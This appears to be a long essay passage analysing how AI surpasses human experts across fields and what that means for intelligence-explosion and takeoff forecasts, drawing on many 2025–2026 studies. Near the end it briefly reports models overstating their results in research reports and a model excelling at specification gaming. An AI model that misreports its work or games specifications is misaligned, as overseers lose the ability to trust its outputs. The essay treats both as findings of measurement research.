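Neither figure applies directly to a new field. If existing methods already work there, the time depends mostly on how quickly developers can collect feedback and run the training. If the methods don't work, progress may have to wait for a new idea, as it did in Go, and the figure in decades is the better guide.

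### Whether progress slowed near the human level

Chess programs kept improving after they passed people, and there is little sign that progress slowed as they approached the level of human experts, as we would expect if that level were a natural stopping point. Between 1957 and 2006 the best program's rating rose from about 800 to 2902, or 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558, which is 47 points a year since 2006. The first rating is doubtful, and with so few dates we can't rule out a temporary pause before 2006.

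Chess programs took a long time to pass through the expert range because that range is wide. AI Impacts puts professional level at a rating of about 2200. At 43 points a year, a program would need 16 years to climb from there to the highest human rating. Go programs passed through the top of the range much faster. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and by the following year it and its successors had gained more than 1,400 rating points.

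Progress in draughts ended because of a limit in the game itself. Researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Tinsley had already come close to perfect play, losing only five games between 1950 and 1992, according to *CHINOOK* (1996). A program could therefore be only slightly better than him against strong opponents, although it might still learn to beat weaker players more often.

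Relying on human data doesn't seem to have slowed machines' progress through the range of human skill. The fastest such progress that AI Impacts (2020) lists was on ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph. Systems trained on labels supplied by people took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, though that is a much smaller gap than the one between a beginner and a world champion.

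Human data is more likely to limit a system that is already near the top of the human range. AlphaStar, for example, had to train on game results to improve beyond what it had learned by imitation.

It is hard to learn more than this from the historical record. Nearly every program that passed the best players used search, learned from results, or both, so there are few programs that only imitated people to compare them with. The list also leaves out fields where machines stalled just below the experts, because those fields have no crossing time to report. The controlled experiments in Go and Diplomacy are better evidence about the effect of the training signal.

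Whether progress "slowed" also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, unlike temperature, where each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. A 200-point Elo lead gives the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale, but climbing from 2700 to 2900 may take far more new skill than climbing from 900 to 1100. So we can be fairly confident about which program was stronger, but much less confident about how quickly programs improved.

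### Placing language models among people

Language models have no equivalent of a chess rating, because they do many things and each test covers only a few of them. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place them on a single scale alongside people. It extended the Rosetta Stone framework, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had built to compare models that had not been given the same tests. The framework estimates a difficulty for each test and a capability for each model by finding the values that best fit the known scores. The lab added groups of people as if they were models, using human scores from published papers.

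On the resulting scale, average people had a capability of 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54 and experts in the relevant field 2.54. Committees of experts reached 2.97 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, reached 2.81. By this measure, models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and individual experts in 2025. The lab extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would reach the top performers in October 2027, with a 95 per cent interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

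The human levels on the scale are much less certain than their decimal places suggest, because most groups have only two to four scores. The level for top performers is based on two scores, one from a top player on a test called GeoBench and the other from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who got 90 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. The skilled generalists' score on the same set came from a single computer science student. If the medallist had scored lower, the projected date could have been quite different.

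The lab also left out 8 of its 38 tests because different questions were hard for people than for models. With all 38 included, average people ranked above the experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which were easy for them but hard for models, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. As the lab says, a single scale therefore makes sense only for technical and scientific questions.

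One reader objected that models can't have passed average people and experts, since both still have jobs. The lab replied that it was comparing accuracy on closed-ended tests, where the leading models had outscored experts with limited time. It did not claim that models could replace them. The projection now looks slow, at least in mathematics. The database stops at GPT-5, and by autumn 2026 newer models had solved hundreds of open problems that any mathematician could have tried.

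### Sudden surges or a gradual rise

Another way to compare models with people is by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. METR timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks, then gave the same tasks to models.

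AI's success rate on METR's tasks falls steeply as the tasks get longer. So as the horizon lengthens, AI should go fairly quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of a particular length to nearly always succeeding. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, first released in April 2026 and revised in July) tests whether ordinary office work follows this pattern.

The study took 6,648 tasks from an official US catalogue of job tasks, keeping only those where a language model might save at least a tenth of the time, and used 12,078 specific examples written for them. Five of 41 models attempted each example. People with experience of the job gave the answers over 60,000 ratings, from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. A 7 meant that the answer was just good enough to use without changes, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was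 better than an average worker's.

Across all models, 60 per cent of answers got at least a 7, 49.7 per cent at least an 8, and 27 per cent a 9. Task length affected success much less than it did in METR's tasks. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate from 60 per cent to about 53 per cent, whereas the slope Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data would lower it to about 34 per cent. Newer models did better than older ones on both short and long tasks, and the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60 to 70 per cent between spring 2024 and summer 2025.

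Mertens and colleagues call this a rising tide rather than a crashing wave. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) somewhat overstates the result, because the two studies measured different work. METR used mainly software and research tasks with definite answers, where one mistake can make a long program fail, whereas a manager might accept a long report despite a weak paragraph. The MIT tasks also had to fit into a prompt and an answer of at most 700 words, so models didn't have to work with files or deal with other people over several days. Both patterns could be right for the kind of work each study measured.

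Part of the apparent speed comes from the choice of measure. In the MIT data, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. When length hardly affects success, even a small improvement lets a model match its old success rate on far longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report success rates.

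METR's own tasks have a related problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes with little real improvement, whereas the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much better model.

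The MIT study provides little evidence about whether AI can surpass experts, because its highest rating, a 9, means only that an answer was better than an average worker's. An answer better than anything the best lawyer in the country could write would get the same 9 as one slightly better than an average lawyer's.

### What seems to decide the order

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed in 2025 that AI is easier to train on a task the easier it is to verify an answer. Wei, a researcher who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make training easier:

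1. Everyone agrees on which answers are good.
2. Checking an answer takes seconds.
3. Many answers can go through the check at once.
4. The check closely tracks the real quality of the answer.
5. Answers can be ranked from better to worse, as well as marked right or wrong.

A sudoku is hard to solve but trivial to check. Anyone can invent a new diet in a minute, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. People can sometimes make checking easier by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics test or a thorough set of tests for a program.

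As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers proposed. He also points out that nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties, since benchmarks without them tend not to become popular. That weakens his argument, because if researchers mostly test AI on checkable tasks, its success on those tests doesn't show how much worse it does on other tasks.

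More recent evidence includes open-ended work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They had agents write research papers on open-ended questions, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. METR also found a gap when it updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful.

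This is better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models are therefore improving at open-ended work too, and comparing that progress with their progress in coding would require the kind of common scale that Lewis says nobody has.

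Other things matter besides verification. A learner gets far more practice if it can simulate the task, as in Go, than if every attempt requires a new patient or takes a year. It gets a better start if people have left a full record of the work, including intermediate steps and mistakes. And it can surpass experts by a wide margin only if they perform well below the best that the task allows.

Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification* reports a talk in which Wei contrasted AI's superhuman results in competition mathematics with its struggles to translate rare languages such as Tlingit. The article attributes the contrast to verification. The amount of training text is a more obvious difference, because models have read an enormous amount of French and very little Tlingit, while a Tlingit speaker can judge a translation about as easily as a French speaker can.

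### Eight fields compared

The table applies these conditions to eight fields. The middle columns are rough judgements. The last column separates what has happened from inferences based on the conditions.

| Field | Checking success | Simulation | Record of the work | Room above experts | Where machines stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Instant, by the rules | Complete | Millions of games | Large in chess and Go, tiny in draughts | Happened: passed the best people |
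| Mathematical proof | Fast if formalised, otherwise slow | Not needed | Many finished proofs, few failed attempts | Large | Happened: solved problems that experts could not |
| Software | Fast for whatever the tests cover | Mostly possible | Very large, including revisions | Large | Happened: rapid gains on tasks with tests. Inference: well-specified work goes first |
| Protein design | Laboratory tests, often days or weeks | Partial | Many known sequences and structures | Large, since nobody can do it by eye | Inference: machines lead where laboratory tests are quick |
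| Diagnosis from scans and tracings | A second test or the patient's later health | Poor | Large, but outcomes are often missing | Large for some diseases | Happened: beat cardiologists at one task. Inference: others with linked outcomes follow |
| Forecasting | Weeks to years, but instant for past events | Only by replaying the past | News, prices and scored forecasts | Unknown | Happened: about level with professional teams |
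| Management | Years, with many possible causes | Poor | Reports, but few of the actual decisions | Probably large | Inference: late to pass the best people |
| Literary writing | Readers disagree | Poor | Very many finished works, few drafts | No agreed limit | Inference: competent early, hard to say when it passes the best |

Protein design differs from the other rows because people have always needed computers for it, so there is no unaided expert to pass. Laboratory tests are a good check because a new protein either sticks to its target or doesn't, but they are much slower than running a program. A developer who could learn from a few dozen laboratory results instead of many thousands would have a large advantage.

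Literary writing, by contrast, has one of the largest records of any human activity, so a model can learn to write a passable short story by imitation alone. Developers can also ask readers which of two stories they prefer and train on the answers, but this rewards what those readers like on a first reading, so a novel that critics dismissed for thirty years before changing their minds would have scored badly.

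### Cases that fit badly

Board games offered instant, perfect feedback from the beginning, yet machines took decades to master them. The first draughts program, which ran in 1951, could check at once whether it had won, but it lacked enough computing power and a good method of learning or searching. Wei's rule therefore predicts at most which tasks get easier once reinforcement learning works well. Nobody could have used it in 1951 to predict how long draughts would take.

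Forecasting fits the pattern badly in the other direction. The best bots caught up with professional teams in roughly a year, even though outcomes are slow to arrive. This may be because developers can train bots on past questions without waiting, and because models had already read a vast amount about politics and business before anyone trained them to forecast. The bots may also have needed only to match people, which is easier than surpassing them.

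The MIT study's results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that how easily answers can be checked is all that determines how well models do in a field. Models produced usable answers to 57.4 per cent of arts and media tasks, 56.0 per cent of management tasks, 55.6 per cent of computing and mathematical tasks, and 49.8 per cent of legal tasks, the lowest share. Under Wei's rule, computing should have been well ahead of management and the arts. The computing tasks took people a little longer on average, but task length had far too little effect to explain the result.

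The most likely explanation is that the study tested a skill that models can learn well by imitation. An answer only had to be just good enough to use to get a 7, and models can learn a lot about meeting that standard from text written by competent people. Checkable feedback should matter more for surpassing experts. The models also wrote short answers without running any code, so they could not use the fast checks that make software a good field for AI.

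A rater can judge whether a plan for reorganising a department looks sensible, but only carrying it out would show whether it works. This lack of outcome data makes a management model hard to grade as well as hard to train, so a score of 56 per cent for management may be weaker evidence of ability than the same score for code. To find out, someone would have to carry out a sample of the plans and see what happened to the departments.

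Software has this problem too. The programmer Alperen Keles argues that a test checks only the facts somebody chose to write down, and that two people would choose different ones for the same system. A program can pass every test and still be confusing to use or impossible to maintain.

This may be one reason why AI does better on tests than at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this difference may come from the extrapolation and how each company defines a task. But these are software companies with plenty of tests and computing power, so even software, a field near the top of the order, contains much work that nobody has yet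 found a quick way to check.

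## What follows for the speed of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Many forecasts of a fast takeoff begin with a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software, the improved AI makes the next improvement sooner, and progress accelerates even though computing hardware hardly grows. This could happen inside data centres, with little contact with the rest of the economy. But if AI must learn from outcomes to surpass experts, the speed of takeoff depends partly on how many outcomes a data centre can produce.

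### Work that leaves no record

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a data centre can't produce enough of them. The argument has five steps:

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need in order to practise most things.
3. Better sample efficiency doesn't help, because for most tasks the data doesn't exist at all.
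4. Simulations and synthetic data can't fill the gap.
5. AI will therefore get the data only by doing real work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects an AI that improves itself in isolation to get better at its tests but not much else.

The third step matters most here. Many people have written about running a company or negotiating a ceasefire, but they mostly recorded descriptions and advice, not the steps they took. Code is an exception because the text is the work. Reed compares training a language model for most other jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

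Reed gives two reasons for the fourth step. First, an AI that practises in a simulated company can't tell whether it is getting better at running a real one. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test. Second, some facts don't exist until people act. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until somebody offers it. The same problem arose on a small scale in Diplomacy, where no amount of self-play could reveal which conventions human players follow.

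The weak point is the claim that the data doesn't exist. A new restaurant owner has no step-by-step record of how other owners did the job either. She learns from books, watching people and a few weeks of mistakes. Descriptions are poor data for today's models, but a learner as efficient as she is could learn a lot from them.

Some evidence also suggests that models are improving at work with no equivalent of the public code archives. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026. This may not contradict Reed, because developers pay professionals to demonstrate many kinds of work, and the models may have learned from these demonstrations. The rate is also still low. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and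 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Reed's description fits current models fairly well, but it is less clear that it would fit a model that learned as people do.

### A learner invented in a data centre

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the same weakness in today's models but reaches the opposite conclusion. Forethought expects AI companies to automate AI research first, because they do this work themselves and can see where their models fail and build training data to fix it. The automated researchers would then invent a learning algorithm that needs about as many examples of each job as a human trainee does, or fewer.

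Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks could work on other tasks too, because learning algorithms generalise much better than the networks they produce, which often generalise badly. The algorithm that trains a network to play chess can also train another to play Go, though the chess network itself can't play Go. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind language models, for text, but it also works for images and sound. Similarly, people can use brains that evolved for life on the savanna to do string theory.

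Reed had anticipated a version of this plan and asked how isolated AI researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems. Forethought answers that digital tasks already vary a great deal. A company could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, test it on accounting software and video games, and then try a few tasks outside the computer. That seems a good answer to Reed's question about choosing an algorithm, but it leaves the other problem, that some facts come into existence only when people act. The new learner would still have to learn management after leaving the data centre, though it could do so quickly.

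Forethought expects two things to slow the explosion. One is the "human-quality ceiling", the quality of the best training data that developers can get from experts or their work. So far, developers have improved their data by filtering out bad text, paying specialists for demonstrations, and having models rebuild software people had already written. To get past the ceiling, AI has to make better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one. Forethought thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

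The other is a "paradigm tax". Forethought dates the start of the explosion to the point where a company's AIs alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. The AIs would then be faster, more numerous and better read than people, but worse at learning from little data. They would understand today's methods because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about them. Once the AIs replaced those methods with their own inventions, they would have no such material to learn from, and they might fall back below the human level until they had written it or become better at learning from little data.

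Forethought would be surprised if these two problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgement with no calculation behind it. Forethought also concedes that the forecast faces a bigger danger, because some improvements in algorithms help only in larger training runs. It classes this as a shortage of computing power, not of data. If holding the size of training runs constant would halve the speed of progress, that could plausibly prevent the explosion altogether.

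### Does the handicap stay the same?

Forethought argues that losing human data makes every later step harder by about the same amount, so progress still accelerates. That conclusion follows if the handicap is constant. For example, if the first doubling of AI ability would take 10 months and each later one 80 per cent as long as the one before, a constant handicap of 50 per cent would lengthen every doubling by half, but each would still be 20 per cent shorter than the last. If the handicap instead lengthened each successive doubling by a further 30 per cent, progress would no longer accelerate.

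| Step | No handicap | Constant handicap | Growing handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| Second | 8 | 12 | 15.6 |
| Third | 6.4 | 9.6 | 16.2 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 7.7 | 16.9 |

If each step would take a fraction q of the time of the one before if the handicap stayed constant, and the handicap instead grows by a factor g at each step, progress accelerates only while q × g is less than 1. With q at 0.8, progress still accelerates as long as the handicap grows by less than 25 per cent per step. Forethought therefore needs a reason to think the handicap grows slowly, though it doesn't have to be constant. The absence of human data at every step isn't such a reason, because it doesn't show how hard the replacement data is to make.

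In Go, the handicap was probably close to constant. AlphaGo Zero's search found better moves than its network proposed at every level of play, and the rules made it as easy to determine the winner of a superhuman game as of a beginner's. Chess programs also improved about as fast after surpassing people as before.

Elsewhere the handicap could grow for at least two reasons. First, checking may take longer as the work gets better. A bad mistake in a training program shows up within minutes, while a subtle improvement may show up only after many long runs. Second, when people or other models grade the work, they may no longer be able to tell which of two very good answers is better.

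A third reason is that researchers find the easy improvements first, an idea that *An apple picking model for AI R&D* applies to AI research. This was also true in the past, so forecasts that extrapolate from past progress already include some of this effect.

### What a thousand recorded workers could teach

After the intelligence explosion, AI would still have to learn everyone else's job. Forethought suggests that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months. That would yield 333 years of experience, or about eight forty-year careers. At 2,000 working hours a year, this is roughly 670,000 hours, fewer than in the robot demonstrations that have already proved insufficient for today's algorithms. The plan therefore depends on AI that learns as efficiently as people do.

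How much such a learner would gain depends on why the experts in that job stopped improving, and on whether the recordings include results.

| Why experts stop | Recordings of behaviour alone | Recordings linked to later results |
|---|---|---|
| A lifetime is too short | More varied experience than any one person gets | The same, with evidence of what worked |
| Judgement is inconsistent | A more consistent version of current practice | Shared mistakes also become visible |
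| Feedback is missing or late | Little gain | Possibly a large gain |
| Memory and speed are limited | AI may pass people, mainly through faster and larger computation | The same |
| The task allows nothing better | No gain | No gain |

Recording a thousand workers for four months would capture some results, such as whether a plumber's joint leaks, which is clear within minutes. It would not show whether a reorganisation helped a company three years later, and recording ten thousand workers would not make that result arrive sooner. To shorten the wait, developers would need old records in which the results are already known, such as scans from patients whose later diagnoses are on file.

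Psychotherapy shows the difference between copying experts and learning from their results. The 170 therapists who on average gained nothing from experience had about 800 years of practice between them during the study, more than twice as much as in Forethought's example. An AI that copied them would probably get similar results. But the study also measured how each patient's symptoms changed. An AI that had those measurements and recordings of the sessions could compare all the therapists and look for what the successful ones did differently, which no single therapist could do. It might still credit a therapist's methods for results that came from having patients who were easier to treat.

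Companies' know-how often protects them from competitors, but Forethought still expects many to hand over such recordings, either for a very high price or on condition that the resulting AI works only for them. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion. That could happen even if AI surpassed nobody, because a company can replace workers with a system that merely matches them. Recordings therefore support the forecast that AI will quickly automate the economy much better than the forecast that it will quickly surpass the best experts.

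### Copies that learn on the job

An AI that does the job itself also sees what happens when it tries something no person has tried. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects such experience to be the main source of improvement once AI can learn as people do. Many copies of a model would do jobs, and a central model would combine what they learned. Like Reed, Patel thinks AI has to enter the economy to learn the jobs in it, but he expects the result to be a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

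Copies of an AI that pooled their experience would not be limited to what one of them could see in a single lifetime. Suppose a surgeon has a one in a thousand chance of meeting a certain complication during a career. If a thousand copies each do a career's worth of surgery, the chance that at least one of them meets it is 63 per cent. With human sample efficiency, that one case might be enough for all the copies to learn from. A learner that needed a thousand cases would need about a million careers' worth of surgery.

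Pooling experience across copies doesn't make the results of decisions arrive sooner, however. A thousand copies that each work for a month collect 83 years of experience between them, but they don't see any result that takes more than a month to appear.

Patel argues that even this would not put one company far ahead of the rest. The first thousand copies working as consultants would learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth would seldom see anything new. He also expects the ability to learn on the job to arrive gradually, with competitors copying each advance. In December 2025 he thought it might take another 5 to 10 years for AI to learn on the job as well as people do.

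Patel is sceptical of Forethought's order of events. Researchers have looked for a human-like learning algorithm for most of a century, and he finds it very implausible that AIs without a child's ability to learn would find it. By June 2026, he was treating this as an open question in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He complained that people either dismiss the idea that AI could speed up AI research or assume that "God pops out the other end".

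The best reply is that an inventor doesn't need to have the ability it invents. Evolution isn't an efficient learner, but it produced efficient learners. Language models also learn inefficiently, yet they have solved problems with checkable answers that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. Sample efficiency is fairly easy to check, because a researcher can train a small network on a fixed amount of text and measure how well it predicts new text, as Kim and colleagues did.

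### Whether a brain-like learner would pass people faster

Steven Byrnes expects a much sharper takeoff than Patel does. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to a high level and then leaves them near a natural ceiling. He expects a different kind of AI, closer to the brain, to replace them. It would learn more like AlphaZero, building its understanding from scratch. Reaching human understanding would be hard, but an algorithm that got that far could improve further with a little more research and training.

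Byrnes guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence, and that the change would take two years at most. It might even happen within a single training run. Unlike Forethought's forecast, his doesn't depend on AI improving AI, because he expects the speed to come from the new algorithm itself.

One commenter on the post objected that a weaker version would come first, and that developers would combine it with language models and with imitation, which would smooth out the change. On the commenter's scale, the best Go player is about 4.5 standard deviations above the median player, and strongly superhuman play starts about 3 standard deviations above that. The commenter estimated that multiplying AlphaZero's training compute by ten added perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations, so going from the best human to strongly superhuman would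 take about 6 to 30 times as much compute. The commenter expects future AI to gain only 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase when it reaches the level of the best people, and at that rate it would need about 300 times as much.

How hard it would be to scale up hardware 300 times depends on how much the first human-level system needs. Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train such a system, in which case a company with a data centre could use 300 times as much hardware in an afternoon. The commenter expects the first version to need an enormous cluster. Building one 300 times larger would then take years, and avoiding the need for it would take a great deal of further research.

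Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful. The brain's algorithm might therefore consist of twenty separate innovations, and AI developers who had found only some of them would have a system of middling ability. Byrnes replied that the partial versions would do only what language models could already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was almost finished.

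The same commenter suggested that learning from other people, which is how people learn most of what they know, may also slow down near the human level. A student can learn calculus in a year because somebody teaches her what the mathematicians who invented it had to work out without a teacher. Researchers usually compare the efficiency of people and machines on skills that somebody already has. A machine that matched people on such skills might reach the level of the best experts quickly and then advance only as fast as experts make discoveries.

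The comparison with AlphaZero also assumes a task that the learner can try as often as it likes. Byrnes imagines a superintelligence that doesn't know every field from the start but could spend a day on cryptocurrency, reading everything and experimenting with the code, and become better at it than any expert. Code gives results immediately, but even a much better learner would have to wait a season to find out whether a restaurant's new menu was a good idea. His argument is therefore strongest for fields with quick feedback, and AI research may be one of them.

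### Tests of AI on AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. In each of eight research tasks, such as selecting training data, the model under test described an experiment in words, and a second model, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt got up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts also took part under the same conditions. At least two tried each task, and the best human attempt was the standard for comparison.

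Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). It typically needed about 17 hours of computing to reach a result that took the expert 40. The standard is, on average, the best of three people rather than of 24. The experts could not use AI to design experiments. Their attempts cost about $9,100 each, compared with $282 for the model's.

The efficiency of the leading models on this test has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models' speed at reaching a good result is therefore improving more quickly than their ability to produce a result that no expert reached.

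The models' methods were not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. Many combined or adapted published techniques, and none contained a component missing from the literature. The human solutions contained no such component either, so this doesn't show that the experts were more inventive. But the experts were better at distinguishing real improvements from chance. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

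One part of the study comes close to testing whether the handicap stays the same. On four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method, so models had to judge their own progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Although Opus 5.0 had started out eight times as efficient, both models lost a little over half their efficiency, as we would expect if the handicap were constant. However, neither drop was statistically significant, and neither model was clearly above the experts, so the result is weak evidence about models that surpass them.

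Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing forecasting model, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that unmeasured skills, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast. In a second model, progress could sustain itself if AI directed all the research, but this became much less likely if a third of the spending still went to human researchers. Ho and Whitfill, who write for Epoch AI, warn that the data behind the debate about an intelligence explosion are less reliable than most people realise, and recommend more experiments.

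Inventing a method is harder than choosing experiments for a fixed problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, although the experiments cost thousands of dollars in computing. The models also overstated their results in their reports. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the human method was a published success and most attempts at invention fail. But inaccurate reports are a serious problem for any plan in which AI produces and grades its own training data.

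OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's agents contribute to its research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These rates depend partly on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. According to Fortune (2026), in September a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks on which agents spent four to eight hours. People also set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

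Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal measure of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports. AI's contribution may have grown between the two accounts, or it may already have been large but only enough to keep progress on its old trend as improvements became harder to find. The October account deserves more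 weight for the period it covers because it is based on measurements.

### How checkable research progress is

AI research has some of the quickest and some of the slowest checks of any field. Scoring a solution in TasteVal usually takes less than ten minutes. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, a program measures the result and can repeat the measurement 200 times. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable set a record in this contest with its own new ideas, while earlier models had mostly shortened the training schedule. According to the title, Fable also excelled at specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

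The success rates of OpenAI's agents don't closely track how easy the work is to check. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, even though such code is fairly easy to test. Monitoring a training run may be an easier job.

No program can check whether a research question is worth asking. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers' own agreement was about 77 per cent. Because the right answers are expert opinions, a model can match the experts on this test but can't show better judgement than theirs. In TasteVal, experiments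 decided the score, so a model could surpass the experts, and one did. To train a model to choose research questions better than people do, a company would need to know which past choices led to useful results, and finding out can take years.

Testing whether an idea that works in a small experiment also works in a frontier model falls between these extremes. The test can require a training run that lasts months and occupies much of a company's hardware. During a software intelligence explosion, hardware by definition grows little, so a company could not do many more such runs however many AI researchers it had. A new learning algorithm would have to pass this test too. If the improvements that small experiments can reveal run out first, each later step will depend more on large runs, and limited hardware will slow progress more.

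AI could avoid some of this by predicting results instead of waiting for them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of that gap by about October 2030. The experiments were all small, though, and nobody has published a similar test for frontier training runs.
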